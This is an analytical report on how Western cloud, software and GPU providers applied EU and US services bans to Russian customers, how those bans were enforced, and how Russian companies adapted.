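By March 2022, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped accepting new cloud contracts in Russia but were still serving existing customers, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Amazon said on 8 March that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had no data centres or offices there. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described his company's withdrawal as compliance with "governmental sanctions decisions", in a statement quoted in The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*. Sanctions already covered some Russian banks and sensitive technology, but the EU did not ban business software until 21 months later.

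Oracle and the German company SAP, which both sell ERP systems, announced in the same month that they were suspending their Russian business. Oracle's exit was harder on customers. The head of a Russian manufacturers' association told Forbes that Oracle "left more abruptly, along with prepaid licenses", and that distributors and customers sued each other.

Other companies let contracts run out. The Australian company Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software, stopped renewing licences for customers in Russia and Belarus after 31 October 2022, according to its *October 2022 Update* (2022). Customers who ran its Server product on their own machines lost support and updates, much as the EU's software ban later required for the products it lists.

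These withdrawals make the bans' effects hard to measure. If the Moscow pump maker lost its Atlassian updates in 2022, the EU could not have caused that loss in 2023. But a company that already had an AWS account might have kept it for years. Kozlov found that AWS was still supporting existing Russian clients after the German host Ionos had announced a complete stop.

In December 2023, the German hosting company Hetzner went much further than the law required, since Article 5n did not ban ordinary server rental then and still doesn't. Hetzner told customers that it could no longer have contracts with anyone who had a Russian postal address on file and would end their services on 31 January 2024. LowEndBox's *Hetzner Tells Russian Customers to Get Lost* (2023) reproduces the notice, which attributes the decision to the "tense geopolitical situation" and unspecified changes in the law.

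Hetzner was also under pressure from Russia. That December the Russian internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, had opened proceedings against Hetzner, AWS and nine other hosts under a law that requires large foreign internet companies to set up a formal presence there. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported the following April that Hetzner had formally notified the regulator of its departure.

### Microsoft's missed deadline

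Microsoft began writing to Russian corporate customers in early March 2024. In the letter, quoted by BleepingComputer (2024), it said that EU sanctions prohibited it from supplying "certain management or design software" to companies incorporated in Russia. It would end the affected subscriptions by 20 March, less than three weeks later, after which customers would lose access to the products and any data stored in them.

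The letter did not name the products. The list of more than 50 products that circulated in Russia came from the reseller Softline and the news agency TASS. It included the business intelligence tool Power BI and Dynamics 365, which combines enterprise resource planning with customer management. Both clearly fit the EU's annex of banned software. The list also included the Azure cloud platform, OneDrive file storage and Excel, which are not obvious matches. Softline was selling help with moving to Russian alternatives at the time, so it had some reason to publish a long list.

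After talks with Microsoft, Softline first reported that the company's cut-off would be delayed to the end of March. The disconnections actually began on the evening of 16 May, 57 days after the legal deadline, and proceeded in batches of five to ten customers, according to Interfax's *Microsoft starts rolling disconnection of its cloud products in Russia* (2024). Interfax named Power BI, Project and the diagram program Visio as affected products.

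Microsoft does not seem to have explained the delay. In its letter, it allowed for a delay by promising termination "absent future EU guidance" or an authorisation, and it may have obtained an authorisation privately. If it didn't, it supplied software for eight weeks when, by its own reading of the law, it was not allowed to. Russian media were still reporting disabled Microsoft subscriptions in September, so the cut-offs may have continued for months.

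Amazon's actions are less clear. Softline said that Amazon, like Microsoft, had officially notified it of a suspension. When The Record asked, AWS said only that it had not accepted new Russian customers since March 2022 and that this policy had not changed.

### The closures of September 2024

The American ban affected a different group of companies. OFAC gave them three months' notice, and the messaging service Slack began warning Russian users within three days. In *New US sanctions hit mid-tier online providers*, the Russian news outlet The Bell counted more than a dozen well-known services that left over the following months, most of them tools for small teams. They included the website builders Wix and Ecwid, the workplace tools Notion and Coda, and Recraft, an AI service for designers. People from Russia had founded at least half of them.

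Recraft left even though OFAC's determination does not mention AI. The determination lists design software, but under "design and manufacturing", alongside programs for factories and buildings. It is unclear whether that category covers a tool that generates illustrations, and a small company may not want to pay a lawyer to find out.

Google, which can afford extensive legal advice, was more selective. It closed BigQuery, its data warehouse service, in Russia. The Bell found that Russian state media were wrong to report that Google had also restricted new accounts there to comply with the sanctions. OFAC's list covers data warehouses but not email accounts, so Google followed the list's wording fairly closely.

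Miro, which makes an online whiteboard, reversed its policy on free accounts the day before the ban took effect. In August, its community team had written in a reply to Abramov's forum thread *Blocking account because of sanctions* (2024) that Miro had to stop serving accounts registered in Russia or Belarus, including free ones. On 11 September, the company announced in a reply to Reading L's question *Will Free Accounts based in Russia be able to use Miro?* (2024) that free accounts could stay. Paid accounts with Russian billing details would become free ones when their subscriptions ended.

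Miro's new policy doesn't fully follow from the determination. If the determination covers whiteboard software, giving it away is as illegal as selling it, and if not, Miro could have kept its paying customers. But OFAC's published answers allow Russians to keep using some free web applications, so the compromise may have seemed safest.

### AI and GPU providers since November 2025

No European GPU cloud or AI company seems to have publicly announced that it cut off Russian customers because of the November 2025 bans. There may have been few left to cut off, since Hetzner had dropped every customer with a Russian address almost two years earlier and AWS had stopped accepting new ones in 2022. But companies also leave without announcing it, as The Bell noted in 2024, and a provider that had rented GPUs to a Russian company until the bans took effect would have little to gain from announcing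 that it had stopped.

There is no public case of a provider applying the GPU ban to a difficult customer. Evidence of how providers find Russian customers comes from the earlier withdrawals and the software bans.

### How a provider identifies a Russian customer

The EU ban applies to entities established in Russia, and the OFAC ban applies to persons located there. Providers have to infer establishment or location from their account, payment and network records, and their published rules differ a good deal on which of these records to act on.

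Notion closes any workspace that has ever had Russian billing details, according to its *Restrictions for customers based in Russia*. Users of other workspaces lose access only while they are in Russia. Help Scout's *Restricted Access for Russia and Belarus* describes similar rules for its customer-support software, but refers only to the billing address, not its history. Wix blocks residents of Russia and lets people appeal if it has wrongly identified them as residents.

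| Provider | What it checks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzner | Russian postal address on the account | Contract ends |
| Microsoft | Customer incorporated in Russia | Affected subscriptions end |
| Notion | Any Russian billing details, past or present | Workspace closes permanently |
| Notion | User's current location | Access stops until the user leaves Russia |
| Help Scout | Billing address in Russia or Belarus | Account closes |
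| Help Scout | User's current location | Access stops from there only |
| Wix | Residence in Russia | Account blocked, subject to appeal |

Registration data goes out of date. Abramov opened a Miro account in Russia and later left the country, but still received the warning. The pump maker could also easily hide that it is in Russia by entering an address in Almaty. A postal address also can't show whether the customer is a company or a private person, which matters under EU law.

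Billing details are harder to fake, since a bank has usually checked who owns the card. But cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad after Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022. After that, a Russian card in a provider's records mostly showed where the customer used to be. Notion's rule counts past billing, so it catches emigrants but would miss a Moscow company that had always paid through a Kazakh affiliate.

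Network location is the most current signal, but business trips and VPNs make it unreliable. Notion and Help Scout block people with Russian network addresses but restore access when they leave the country, which is a suitably mild response to such a signal. Miro's support staff told one paying customer that what mattered was the team's billing country, not its users' network addresses, according to a message posted by Anastasiia4432 (2024). So companies subject to the same American ban gave opposite answers about whether a member of a foreign team could use their service from Moscow.

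Documents are better evidence, but they take more work for both users and companies. Before reversing a block, Wix asks for an official document with the user's name, plus proof of residence from the last three months, such as a utility bill. Its staff then take a few working days to review the case. That works for a website builder whose customers stay for years, but someone who wants a GPU for an afternoon will probably go elsewhere.

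Some providers leave part of the enforcement to their customers. The survey company Qualtrics blocked access from Russia and Belarus and asked organisations to make sure that none of their own people were using its services in Russia (Qualtrics, *Important Update*, 2024). A university or multinational knows where its staff are and may well cooperate, but a customer that is hiding its Russian users won't.

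Resellers can know more about customers than these records show. Softline dealt directly with Microsoft's Russian customers, knew which companies they were and passed on the warnings. But because a reseller earns money on each sale, it may prefer not to tell the vendor who the customer is, as SAP and Microsoft had both learned before the IT bans existed.

### What SAP and Microsoft had already paid for

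In April 2021, SAP agreed to pay more than $8 million to settle American investigations into its sales to Iran. According to the US Justice Department's announcement, SAP and its partners released software, upgrades or patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia knew to be Iranian fronts. Separately, about 2,360 people in Iran used cloud services that SAP companies ran from the United States.

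The two failures had different causes. The partners knew who the customers were and sold to them anyway. SAP lacked even a basic check to block downloads from Iranian network addresses, and senior managers knew this but did not fix it for years. The cloud services belonged to companies SAP had bought, and SAP's own audits had found that these companies had weak sanctions controls.

In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million in a settlement with OFAC and BIS. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, most involving blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea. Microsoft sold many of the licences involved through resellers and did not always get the final customer's name. When it did, its screening could miss a blocked company whose name was in Cyrillic. Some employees of its Russian subsidiary also appear to have used a pseudonym to get a blocked company's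 subsidiary through the checks.

SAP's case involved an embargo on a whole country, and Microsoft's mostly involved named targets and occupied territory, so neither concerned a ban on a type of service. Both were about remote users and resellers, and they showed large vendors that American authorities would hold them responsible for customers they had never dealt with. The penalties were small for companies of that size, but SAP spent more than three times its penalty on fixing its controls.

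### Over-compliance and its costs

A small software company risks far more than it earns by serving a small Russian customer. OFAC can penalise an American company that did not know it was breaking the rules, and the maximum civil penalty is more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A small Russian team might bring in a few hundred dollars a year, so few managers would pay for legal advice to keep it as a customer.

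The Bell describes much of the 2024 withdrawal as over-compliance, because OFAC meant to exempt ordinary online communication and many of the departing services seemed to qualify. Notion is a weak example, since OFAC's list includes project management software and many companies use Notion for that. Several companies gave stronger examples when they closed the accounts of people who had moved to places such as Berlin and had once paid with a Russian card. OFAC's determination did not require this, because it covers persons located in Russia.

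Help Scout said in its notice that it cut off users in Belarus because of American sanctions, but it linked to OFAC's determination, which doesn't apply to Belarus. Qualtrics cited both the determination and the BIS rule, which does apply to Belarus, though only for copies of software. A company may have good reasons to leave Belarus, but if it cites a law, that law should cover what it is cutting off there.

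The bans harmed people they weren't aimed at. About 2,500 small and medium-sized businesses were affected when Wix and Ecwid left, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian IT sector hit by latest round of US sanctions*. Hetzner's address rule ended the hosting contract of Agentura.ru, a site that has investigated Russia's intelligence services since 2000. "I wonder who this helps," its founder Andrei Soldatov wrote, as quoted in Meduza's *German web hosting provider cancels watchdog website Agentura.ru's hosting contract* (2023). The EU's derogation for civil society work doesn't oblige anyone to provide a service, so it doesn't help when a host has decided to leave.

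A government that wanted to isolate the Russian economy might not mind this. Some of the customers who lost access were Russian companies that the Council or OFAC would gladly have included in the bans. But neither body controls who loses access, which depends on each provider's legal budget and appetite for risk.

### Nayara Energy

Microsoft's dispute with the Indian oil company Nayara Energy in July 2025 is the clearest case of a provider cutting off a large customer outside Russia. Nayara's refinery at Vadinar has about 8% of India's refining capacity, and the company has about 7% of the country's filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July as part of its 18th package, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company within days.

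Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara's employees lost Outlook email and Teams messaging, and that the company turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for temporary email. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes a statement in which Nayara also complained that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data despite "fully paid-up licences".

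The sanction at issue was Regulation 269/2014, under which the EU had listed Nayara. It freezes a target's assets and forbids anyone bound by EU law to make funds or "economic resources" available to it. The regulation defines economic resources as assets of any kind, including intangible ones, that the target could use to obtain money, goods or services. Article 5n, which belongs to a separate law, did not apply because Nayara is an Indian company, so it is not "established in Russia", and it was using the email itself, not passing it on to Rosneft. Email isn't on the EU's list of banned software either.

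It's debatable whether an email subscription fits that definition. A transferable software licence looks like an asset because it can be resold. Access to a mailbox is useful to a refinery, but the refinery can't easily exchange it for anything. It's also unclear why EU law would govern this contract, since Microsoft is American and the customer is Indian. The EU's rules would apply if one of Microsoft's European subsidiaries supplied the service, or if Microsoft did part of the business in the EU.

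Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that it rested only on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions. It petitioned the Delhi High Court for an interim order to restore the service, on the ground that Microsoft had breached its contract. On 28 July the court issued notice to Microsoft. Service came back at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025), whose parent company was also the one supplying Nayara's emergency email. (Press accounts disagree about when the outage began, with dates from about 22 July to 28 July.)

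A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was "committed to supporting all its customers in India and worldwide" and was in talks with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Microsoft did not say publicly which rule had required the suspension or what had changed.

The judge in Nayara's case recorded that the immediate problem was over, told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns and let Nayara return to court if the service failed again, as WorldECR (2025) also reports. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, which is true only in a limited sense, because the court did not rule on what EU sanctions require or on whether they excuse a breach of an Indian contract.

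The EU's listing of Nayara had not changed between Microsoft's first acting on it and 30 July, so Microsoft either changed its reading of the law, found another way to supply the service or received some assurance from officials. In any case, Microsoft made both decisions, and a court date in Delhi seems to have hastened the second. A smaller customer in a country that matters less to Microsoft might have waited longer.

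Nayara also had problems besides the loss of email. The refinery had to cut production because it was running out of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Microsoft's suspension attracted attention because it was so quick. A cloud provider can disable an account immediately, without the negotiation a shipowner needs to get out of a charter.

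### Penalties and prosecutions

OFAC normally publishes its settlements and has published none under the 2024 determination, so it probably hasn't penalised anyone under it yet. Companies may still have broken the ban. SAP settled more than three years after the last sales in its case, and Microsoft four years after. On that timetable, the first case about conduct in late 2024 might not appear before 2028.

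The lack of public enforcement cases is weaker evidence in Europe, because each member state enforces the bans itself and not all of them publish what they do. The EU has tried to make enforcement more uniform through Directive 2024/1226, which requires every member state to treat serious, intentional breaches of EU sanctions as crimes. Member states had until 20 May 2025 to write the directive into national law.

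Germany's act of 3 February 2026, the *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), came more than eight months late. It sets a prison sentence of three months to five years for providing certain banned services. These include IT consultancy, legal advice, auditing, engineering and any "similar" service. The same sentence applies to anyone who gives a listed company economic resources, which was the question in the Nayara case.

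The act does not name AI services or GPU rental. A prosecutor would have to argue that renting out a GPU is similar to IT consultancy, and the defence could reply that the Commission says cloud services generally fall outside that term. The newest EU bans, which cover computing most explicitly, may therefore be among the harder ones to prosecute in Germany. Software cases are easier to prosecute, because the act also covers the sale and supply of goods, and German trade law counts software as goods.

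Enforcement resources are also modest. The government's draft provided for 27 additional customs staff, at a cost of about €1.6 million in 2026, according to the Bundestag. Their work will cover all types of sanctions, as well as a new coordination office and requests from other member states. The act also lets officials prioritize cases by how serious the danger is, so minor software cases, such as one over a cancelled whiteboard subscription, are unlikely to come first.

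### Germany's general approval

The European Commission and Germany have openly disagreed over permission to supply Russian customers. After the EU replaced its exemption for Western-owned companies in Russia with a derogation, thousands of routine services within company groups needed authorisation. Germany's export control office, BAFA, responded in 2024 with General Approval No. 42, which covers services and business software for "non-sensitive" recipients in Russia, such as subsidiaries of German companies.

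A company can use the approval without waiting for a decision on its own case. According to the law firm GvW, it must register with BAFA before first using the approval or within 30 days afterwards, and within 30 days of starting a service it must report who provides the service, who receives it and who owns the recipient. If the recipient is a Russian company with EU owners, only the first service must be reported. The Munich manufacturer can therefore run its Moscow plant's ERP system from Germany if it registers and reports the service.

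BAFA originally declared the approval valid throughout the EU. The Commission objected in April 2024 by updating its published answers, and BAFA removed the claim when it reissued the approval that July. BAFA also extended the approval by nine months, as described in Noerr's *Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) extends validity period* (2024). It has since extended the approval again, to 31 March 2027, according to Ost-Ausschuss der Deutschen Wirtschaft's *OA-Update 2026/04* (2026), a newsletter from the association for German business in eastern Europe.

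Besides disputing the claim to EU-wide validity, the Commission argues in *Provision of Services* that a standing permission for a whole sector or activity amounts to an exemption, which only the Council can create. It also relies on a 2015 judgment about a German bank that traded with Iran, in which the Court of Justice held that a national authority must assess requests one at a time and may not approve a category of transactions in advance.

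Germany's approach has a practical justification. The article itself allows services to Western-owned companies in Russia, and BAFA limits the approval to recipients it considers harmless and learns who they are. Checking each request separately would take months of work and would probably lead to the same answer for most of them. The EU could have chosen this system for everyone, as Britain did. The British government's *General trade licence Russia sanctions* (2025) lets vendors supply business software to multinationals that are based outside Russia but have Russian affiliates.

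The Commission seems to have the better legal argument. The 2015 judgment concerned a different regulation, but its reasoning fits Article 5n closely, and Germany's approval does what the Court said an authority may not do. The approval has still been in place for more than two years. A German company that follows it faces little risk of action by the authority that issued it, although a court could still find the approval invalid.

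The approval doesn't cover the manufacturer's French subsidiary, which still has to apply in France. The current version dates from August 2025, before the AI and computing bans, so the group should check with BAFA before giving the Moscow plant an AI assistant or time on the group's GPUs.

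## How have Russian customers responded, and how much have the bans hurt?

Russian companies have kept running the Western software they already had, bought more through intermediaries, switched to Russian suppliers, or turned to providers in countries without such bans. Switching has been slow and expensive. It's unclear how much of the expense comes from the services bans, because many vendors left Russia before the bans and the Russian government was already pushing foreign software out.

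A company's options depend on what it has lost, because installed software keeps working after a cut-off but online software and rented GPUs don't.

### Old and unlicensed copies

When the EU banned business and design software in December 2023, www1.ru's *Russia Lacks Domestic Programs to Replace Sanctioned Software for Large-Scale Production* (2023) warned that even licences Russian companies had already paid for would stop working. This was a real danger for online subscriptions but much less of one for installed programs.

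In June 2024 a reporter from IStories, a Russian investigative outlet, posed as a customer and called suppliers of product lifecycle management software, one of the types on the EU's list. One supplier offered permanent licences for a Siemens system from about 2021 or 2022. It had no recent updates, but the supplier expected it to last another 10 to 15 years and said Siemens couldn't switch it off, because it ran entirely on the customer's own machines. The supplier was trying to make a sale, so the estimate may be optimistic. (The company later told IStories that it had stopped selling licensed Siemens software in 2022.)

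Old software also becomes less secure. Oracle stopped supporting Russian banks that use its databases, and the banks then blocked its updates to keep their systems stable, according to the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions' *Exposing and Exploiting the Kremlin's Software Networks and Dependencies* (2024). The group, which campaigns for tougher sanctions, pointed out that attackers could exploit the unpatched flaws.

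Other companies use copies that the vendor never licensed. One supplier told IStories that the design system it was offering was pirated. Piracy carries some risk even in Russia. Leave Russia, a database of foreign companies' exits, reports that the French vendor Dassault Systèmes has pursued the directors of Russian factories for piracy, with help from the Russian police.

A company that keeps an old system still needs people who understand it. Although SAP no longer supports Russian customers, the state oil company Rosneft advertised for SAP specialists in June and July 2026, according to CNews' *Лицом к Западу. «Роснефть» срочно понадобились специалисты по SAP* (2026). Rosneft can hire Russians to do much of the maintenance that the EU classes as IT consultancy, but they can't supply SAP's own updates.

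AI models with public weights are much like installed software, in that a foreign provider can't take them back once a customer has downloaded them. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its language models on the Qwen models published by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The bank says that building on existing models saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. It still needs chips to run its models.

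### Resellers, affiliates and remote workers

The International Working Group found in January 2024 that Western oilfield software was still available in Russia through local representatives. In some cases, a Western company's former Russian division kept the software when it changed its name or owner. Employees of two Russian suppliers told IStories that they could still get answers from Western technical support. If so, the vendors either didn't know who was asking or didn't check.

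Buying through an intermediary works best for products that only need to be delivered once. Once the pump maker has a working copy of its CAD program, it no longer matters much if the vendor discovers the real buyer. With an online subscription or a rented GPU, the intermediary has to hide the buyer for as long as the service lasts.

Programmers can also keep working for Russian companies from inside the EU, and Latvia has been unusually active in prosecuting them. In February 2026, the Latvian State Security Service announced a case against a resident who it says had programmed remotely for a Russian company since 2022 (*VDD seeks criminal prosecution against a person for providing programming services*, 2026). The announcement cites Article 5n. The agency opened 14 criminal cases over services to Russian companies in three years, 10 of them in 2025, according to Vasileva in the business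 publication Oninvest. One defendant, a lead software engineer, pleaded guilty.

The service's sanctions cases of all kinds rose from seven in 2022 to 22 in 2025, according to BDO (2026), an accounting and advisory firm. The increase could reflect more offences or more investigators. Most of the suspects in the services cases held senior jobs at Russian companies, so we can learn little about cloud providers from these cases.

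Dutch investigators have arrested two people and named a company as a suspect in a case about banned IT services and high-tech exports. Duane Morris' *Netherlands* reports that a linked Russian company's clients included a sanctioned bank and a maker of military helicopters.

In a separate Dutch case, police arrested the co-owners of two hosting companies that had taken over the infrastructure of Stark Industries Solutions, an internet provider under EU sanctions (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Stark was under an asset freeze, so the case isn't a test of Article 5n. But it suggests how a European host might keep serving a banned customer under another company's name.

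### Russian suppliers

Russian suppliers can replace common foreign products fairly easily. The head of a Tatarstan restaurant association estimated in Realnoe Vremya's *How businesses are switching to domestic software* that about 90% of restaurants use Russian software. Many had already used it for years, so the bans explain little of that share.

Large industrial systems are much harder to replace. Big companies keep SAP partly because of the lack of a mature alternative, the cost of moving and the risk to essential processes, according to CNews' *Почему крупный бизнес держится за SAP и какой должна быть российская ERP* (2026). The article features Diasoft, a Russian software company with an interest in how readers think about replacing SAP.

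Ordinary servers are easier to replace, since customers can move their websites or databases to a Russian host. A Russian host can also replace a foreign GPU provider, but only if it has the chips.

### Providers outside the sanctions

Russian companies bought 74.6 billion roubles of foreign IT services in the second quarter of 2026, a little under $1 billion and about 30% more than in the first quarter. These are central bank figures, reported by the newspaper Izvestia and then by CNews' *Импортозамещение дало трещину. Российский бизнес тратит миллиарды на зарубежные ИТ-услуги* (2026). CNews attributes the growth partly to demand for AI and a shortage of suitable hardware in Russia. (It puts the total for the half-year at just over 90 billion roubles, but its quarterly figures add up to 132 billion.)

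This growth came after the EU banned GPU rental, so the ban didn't stop Russian companies from buying IT services abroad. But we can't tell from the total whether they bought from Chinese clouds, Kazakh resellers or European companies selling services that were still legal, or how much they would have bought without the ban.

If the pump maker rents GPUs from a provider outside the bans, it needs no chips of its own and doesn't have to pretend to be someone else. There seems to be no public count of the foreign GPUs Russian companies rent this way.

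| Response | Installed program | Online software | Rented GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or copy an old version | Works, without updates | No help | No help |
| Buy through an intermediary | Works once delivered | Works until the provider notices | Works until the provider notices |
| Switch to a Russian supplier | Works for common products, less well for large ERP and CAD systems | Works for common products | Works if the supplier has enough chips |
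| Switch to a supplier in a third country | Works if it has a comparable product | Works if it has a comparable product | Works if it has spare chips and can take payment |

### How much Western software is still in use?

There doesn't seem to be a consistent set of figures for Western business and design software before and after the bans. The International Working Group's paper gives two earlier figures: Western companies had 60% of the Russian market for oil-reservoir modelling software in 2020, and only 3% of systemically important financial companies had fully replaced their foreign system software by early 2023.

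*Russia is stripping out foreign-made software* (Aris, 2026) reports the official figures for recent years, which come from a federal project that promotes Russian software. Most of the other figures come from Russian technology companies. *No equivalent* (Tunik-Fryz, 2026) describes a survey by Naumen, *Russia Still Relies on Western Backup Software Despite Push for Domestic IT* (The Moscow Times, 2026) describes a study by K2Tech, and *Over 60% of Russian companies continue using Microsoft services* (TASS) describes research by Kontur.Tolk. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua gives an estimate from an association of software developers.

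| Who measured it | Method and date | Result | Commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal project | Official data, end of 2025 | 76.29% of software in federal bodies and state companies is Russian | No, but the government set the target |
| Federal project | Official data, end of 2025 | 68.72% of software in regional governments is Russian | No, but the government set the target |
| Federal project | Official data, end of 2025 | 51.1% of organisations in key sectors have switched their core software | No, but the government set the target |
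| Developers' association | Estimate for the end of 2025 | 40–45% of critical infrastructure companies have switched | Yes |
| Naumen | Survey of more than 80 managers, reported January 2026 | Over 70% of companies still use foreign software | Yes |
| K2Tech | Procurement requests and a survey of 310 companies, reported March 2026 | About 70% of companies in key sectors use foreign backup software | Yes |
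| Kontur.Tolk | Company research | 61% of companies still use Microsoft services | Yes |

Most of these results can be true at once because they measure different things. If a company uses 49 Russian programs and one foreign one, 98% of its software is Russian, but Naumen would still count it as a user of foreign software. The official figure for key sectors and the developers' estimate measure more similar things but still differ by six to eleven points, perhaps because they cover different groups of companies.

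Companies that sell Russian software or help customers install it benefit if people think much foreign software still needs replacing, while the government benefits if people think the replacement is going well.

Several figures also have little to do with the bans. Backup software and Windows are not on the EU's list of banned software, so the 32% share held by Veeam, an American backup company, in the K2Tech study is not evidence that the EU's ban has failed. Naumen's survey is more relevant because it covers customer databases and project management software but not operating systems.

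### What switching costs

Switching to Russian software can cost several times as much as the software itself, because companies also have to move their data, rewrite the connections between programs and retrain their staff, according to *Импортозамещение с наценкой* (Тарасова, 2026). Some smaller businesses in Tatarstan told Realnoe Vremya that Russian software was cheaper but that training used up the savings.

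The steel company Severstal has faced both disruption and expense. In June 2022, its chief information officer, Sergey Dunaev, said in The Star's *Russian industry faces code crisis as critical software pulled* (2022) that foreign manufacturers often build software into their machines and hide the code from customers. Three years later, its chairman, Alexey Mordashov, said that a Russian alternative to SAP would take more time and money than expected but was a matter of survival, according to Reuters' *Russian billionaire says replacement of SAP software is costly but essential* (2025). Rosneft, by contrast, is still hiring people to run SAP.

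Quick replacements can also cause problems later. CNews' *«Хвосты» от быстрых миграций* (2026) describes growing technical debt (shortcuts that someone will have to fix) at organisations that switched in a hurry. Many of them wrote their own code to connect Russian and foreign products, which makes further changes harder. In banking, Aitov argues in *Import substitution in banks and other critical information infrastructures* (2026) that companies are recording formal success while quality and real security get worse. Aitov heads a financial security commission and knows the industry well, but this is an opinion, and there seems to be no public data on failures or breaches to test it.

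Spending on Russian software is a poor measure of the damage. Investment in Russian IT exceeded 5 trillion roubles in 2025, according to the federal project. If the pump maker spends a million roubles on a Russian CAD program instead of a German one, the money goes to a Russian vendor, and the pump maker loses only any extra cost of switching plus whatever the new program does worse.

### Russia's AI chips and cloud capacity

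The Russian market for rented infrastructure and platforms grew by almost 37% in 2025, to 226.9 billion roubles, according to Cloud4Y, a Russian cloud company citing the trade publication ComNews. Selectel, another Russian provider, said its monthly revenue from GPU cloud servers tripled in the first nine months of 2025. Both companies sell cloud services, so they have a reason to emphasise strong growth.

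The EU's GPU ban can't explain this growth, because it took effect only on 25 November 2025. In the first half of 2026, after the ban, Russian use of cloud GPUs was about six times as high as a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. Some customers may have switched from European to Russian providers, but demand for AI was growing everywhere, and large percentage increases are easy to reach from a small base.

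There doesn't seem to be a public series of Russian GPU rental prices. A shortage of chips should make them more expensive to rent, so prices would help show whether there is one. Without them, we also can't tell how much of Selectel's revenue growth came from renting out more GPUs and how much from charging more for each one.

There is no good public count of Russia's AI chips either, only partial evidence:

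- Selectel advertises Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and offers access to more than 300 generative AI models.
- The state-controlled bank Sber runs its AI on stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese chips and less capable Russian ones, and wants to buy Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.
- HSE University in Moscow plans to open a cluster with a peak of 360 petaflops by the end of 2026, measured in FP4, a low-precision number format.
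- The most common GPU among the Russian companies in bne IntelliNews' report is Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card from 2021.

The US restricted chip exports to Russia in February 2022, before Nvidia began shipping the H100 and H200, so Selectel's H100s and H200s almost certainly reached Russia despite export controls. In February 2025, Dutch investigators arrested a company director on suspicion of evading sanctions by selling Russian buyers at least $24 million of motherboards and graphics cards through third countries, according to WorldECR's *Dutch tech company director arrested over alleged Russia sanctions evasion* (2025).

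The amounts still look small by the standards of leading AI companies. An Nvidia B200 chip can do roughly 10 petaflops in FP4, so the HSE cluster is equivalent to a few dozen of them. That is useful for a university, but training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. The A4000 suits small models and tasks such as checking pump castings for defects. Its popularity suggests that most Russian companies are running AI tools on modest hardware rather than training large models.

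Estimates of Russia's whole AI market differ too widely to show how much the bans have hurt. Gateway House, an Indian foreign policy institute, puts the market at $6.3 billion in 2025, while bne IntelliNews gives $318 million for AI software. The first figure is about 20 times the second, presumably because it includes much more than software.

### What else could explain the damage?

Many vendors left long before the bans. Dassault Systèmes (2022) announced on 9 March 2022 that it was suspending business in Russia, 21 months before the EU banned its kind of software. The problems that Severstal described in June 2022 therefore can't have come from that ban. Visa and Mastercard had also suspended their Russian operations by then, so even a foreign vendor that wanted to keep a small Russian customer might have had no easy way to collect the fee.

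The Russian government has also been restricting foreign software. It began a serious push for domestic technology in the late 2000s and early 2010s, according to DFRLab's *Russia's digital tech isolationism* (2024). Fortune (2016) reported that the telecoms company Rostelecom and Russian Railways were considering at least a partial switch away from suppliers such as SAP and Oracle. In 2016 the digital ministry also opened a register of approved Russian software, which listed more than 18,000 products by January 2024.

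Two newer Russian rules go further. A presidential decree requires government agencies to use only Russian software in critical information infrastructure from 2025. Government Decree 1875 bans purchases of foreign software for state and municipal needs, and by certain other organisations. In March 2026 the finance ministry confirmed that the ban covers SaaS, according to *The Ministry of Finance clarified* (2026), a notice on Tatarstan's public procurement site. A Russian ministry would now break Russian law by buying a German customer database, even if the EU allowed the sale.

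The Moscow Times' *Russian IT Growth Faces an Uncertain Future* (2025) lists Russia's ban on foreign software and promises of state support among the reasons its software industry grew after 2022. It adds that the boost from import substitution had already faded by January 2025. The EU's software ban was then just over a year old, so much of the easy switching may have happened before the EU ban or regardless of it.

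For AI computing, export controls limit which chips Russian clouds can buy, and data centres are also hard to build in Russia. Developers have suspended 38 projects, worth about 168.6 billion roubles of investment, because of high borrowing costs and energy shortages, according to TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026). Even a company that had no trouble getting GPUs could struggle to find a data centre to run them in.

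In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Kiselev puts more weight on Russia's institutions than on sanctions. Kiselev argues that weak property rights and courts that lack independence discourage innovation, and notes that research spending has barely changed as a share of Russian GDP since 2010. The war and the emigration of specialists made things worse. On this account, Russia would be behind in AI even if European providers could still rent GPUs to it.

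### A comparison that would isolate the bans

Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) made the needed comparison, but for goods. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how two groups change over time when a policy affects only one of them. After the war began, Russian imports of sanctioned products from the countries sanctioning them fell by 55%. Imports of the same products from all countries fell by 27% through 2023, because third countries replaced much, but not all, of the lost supply.

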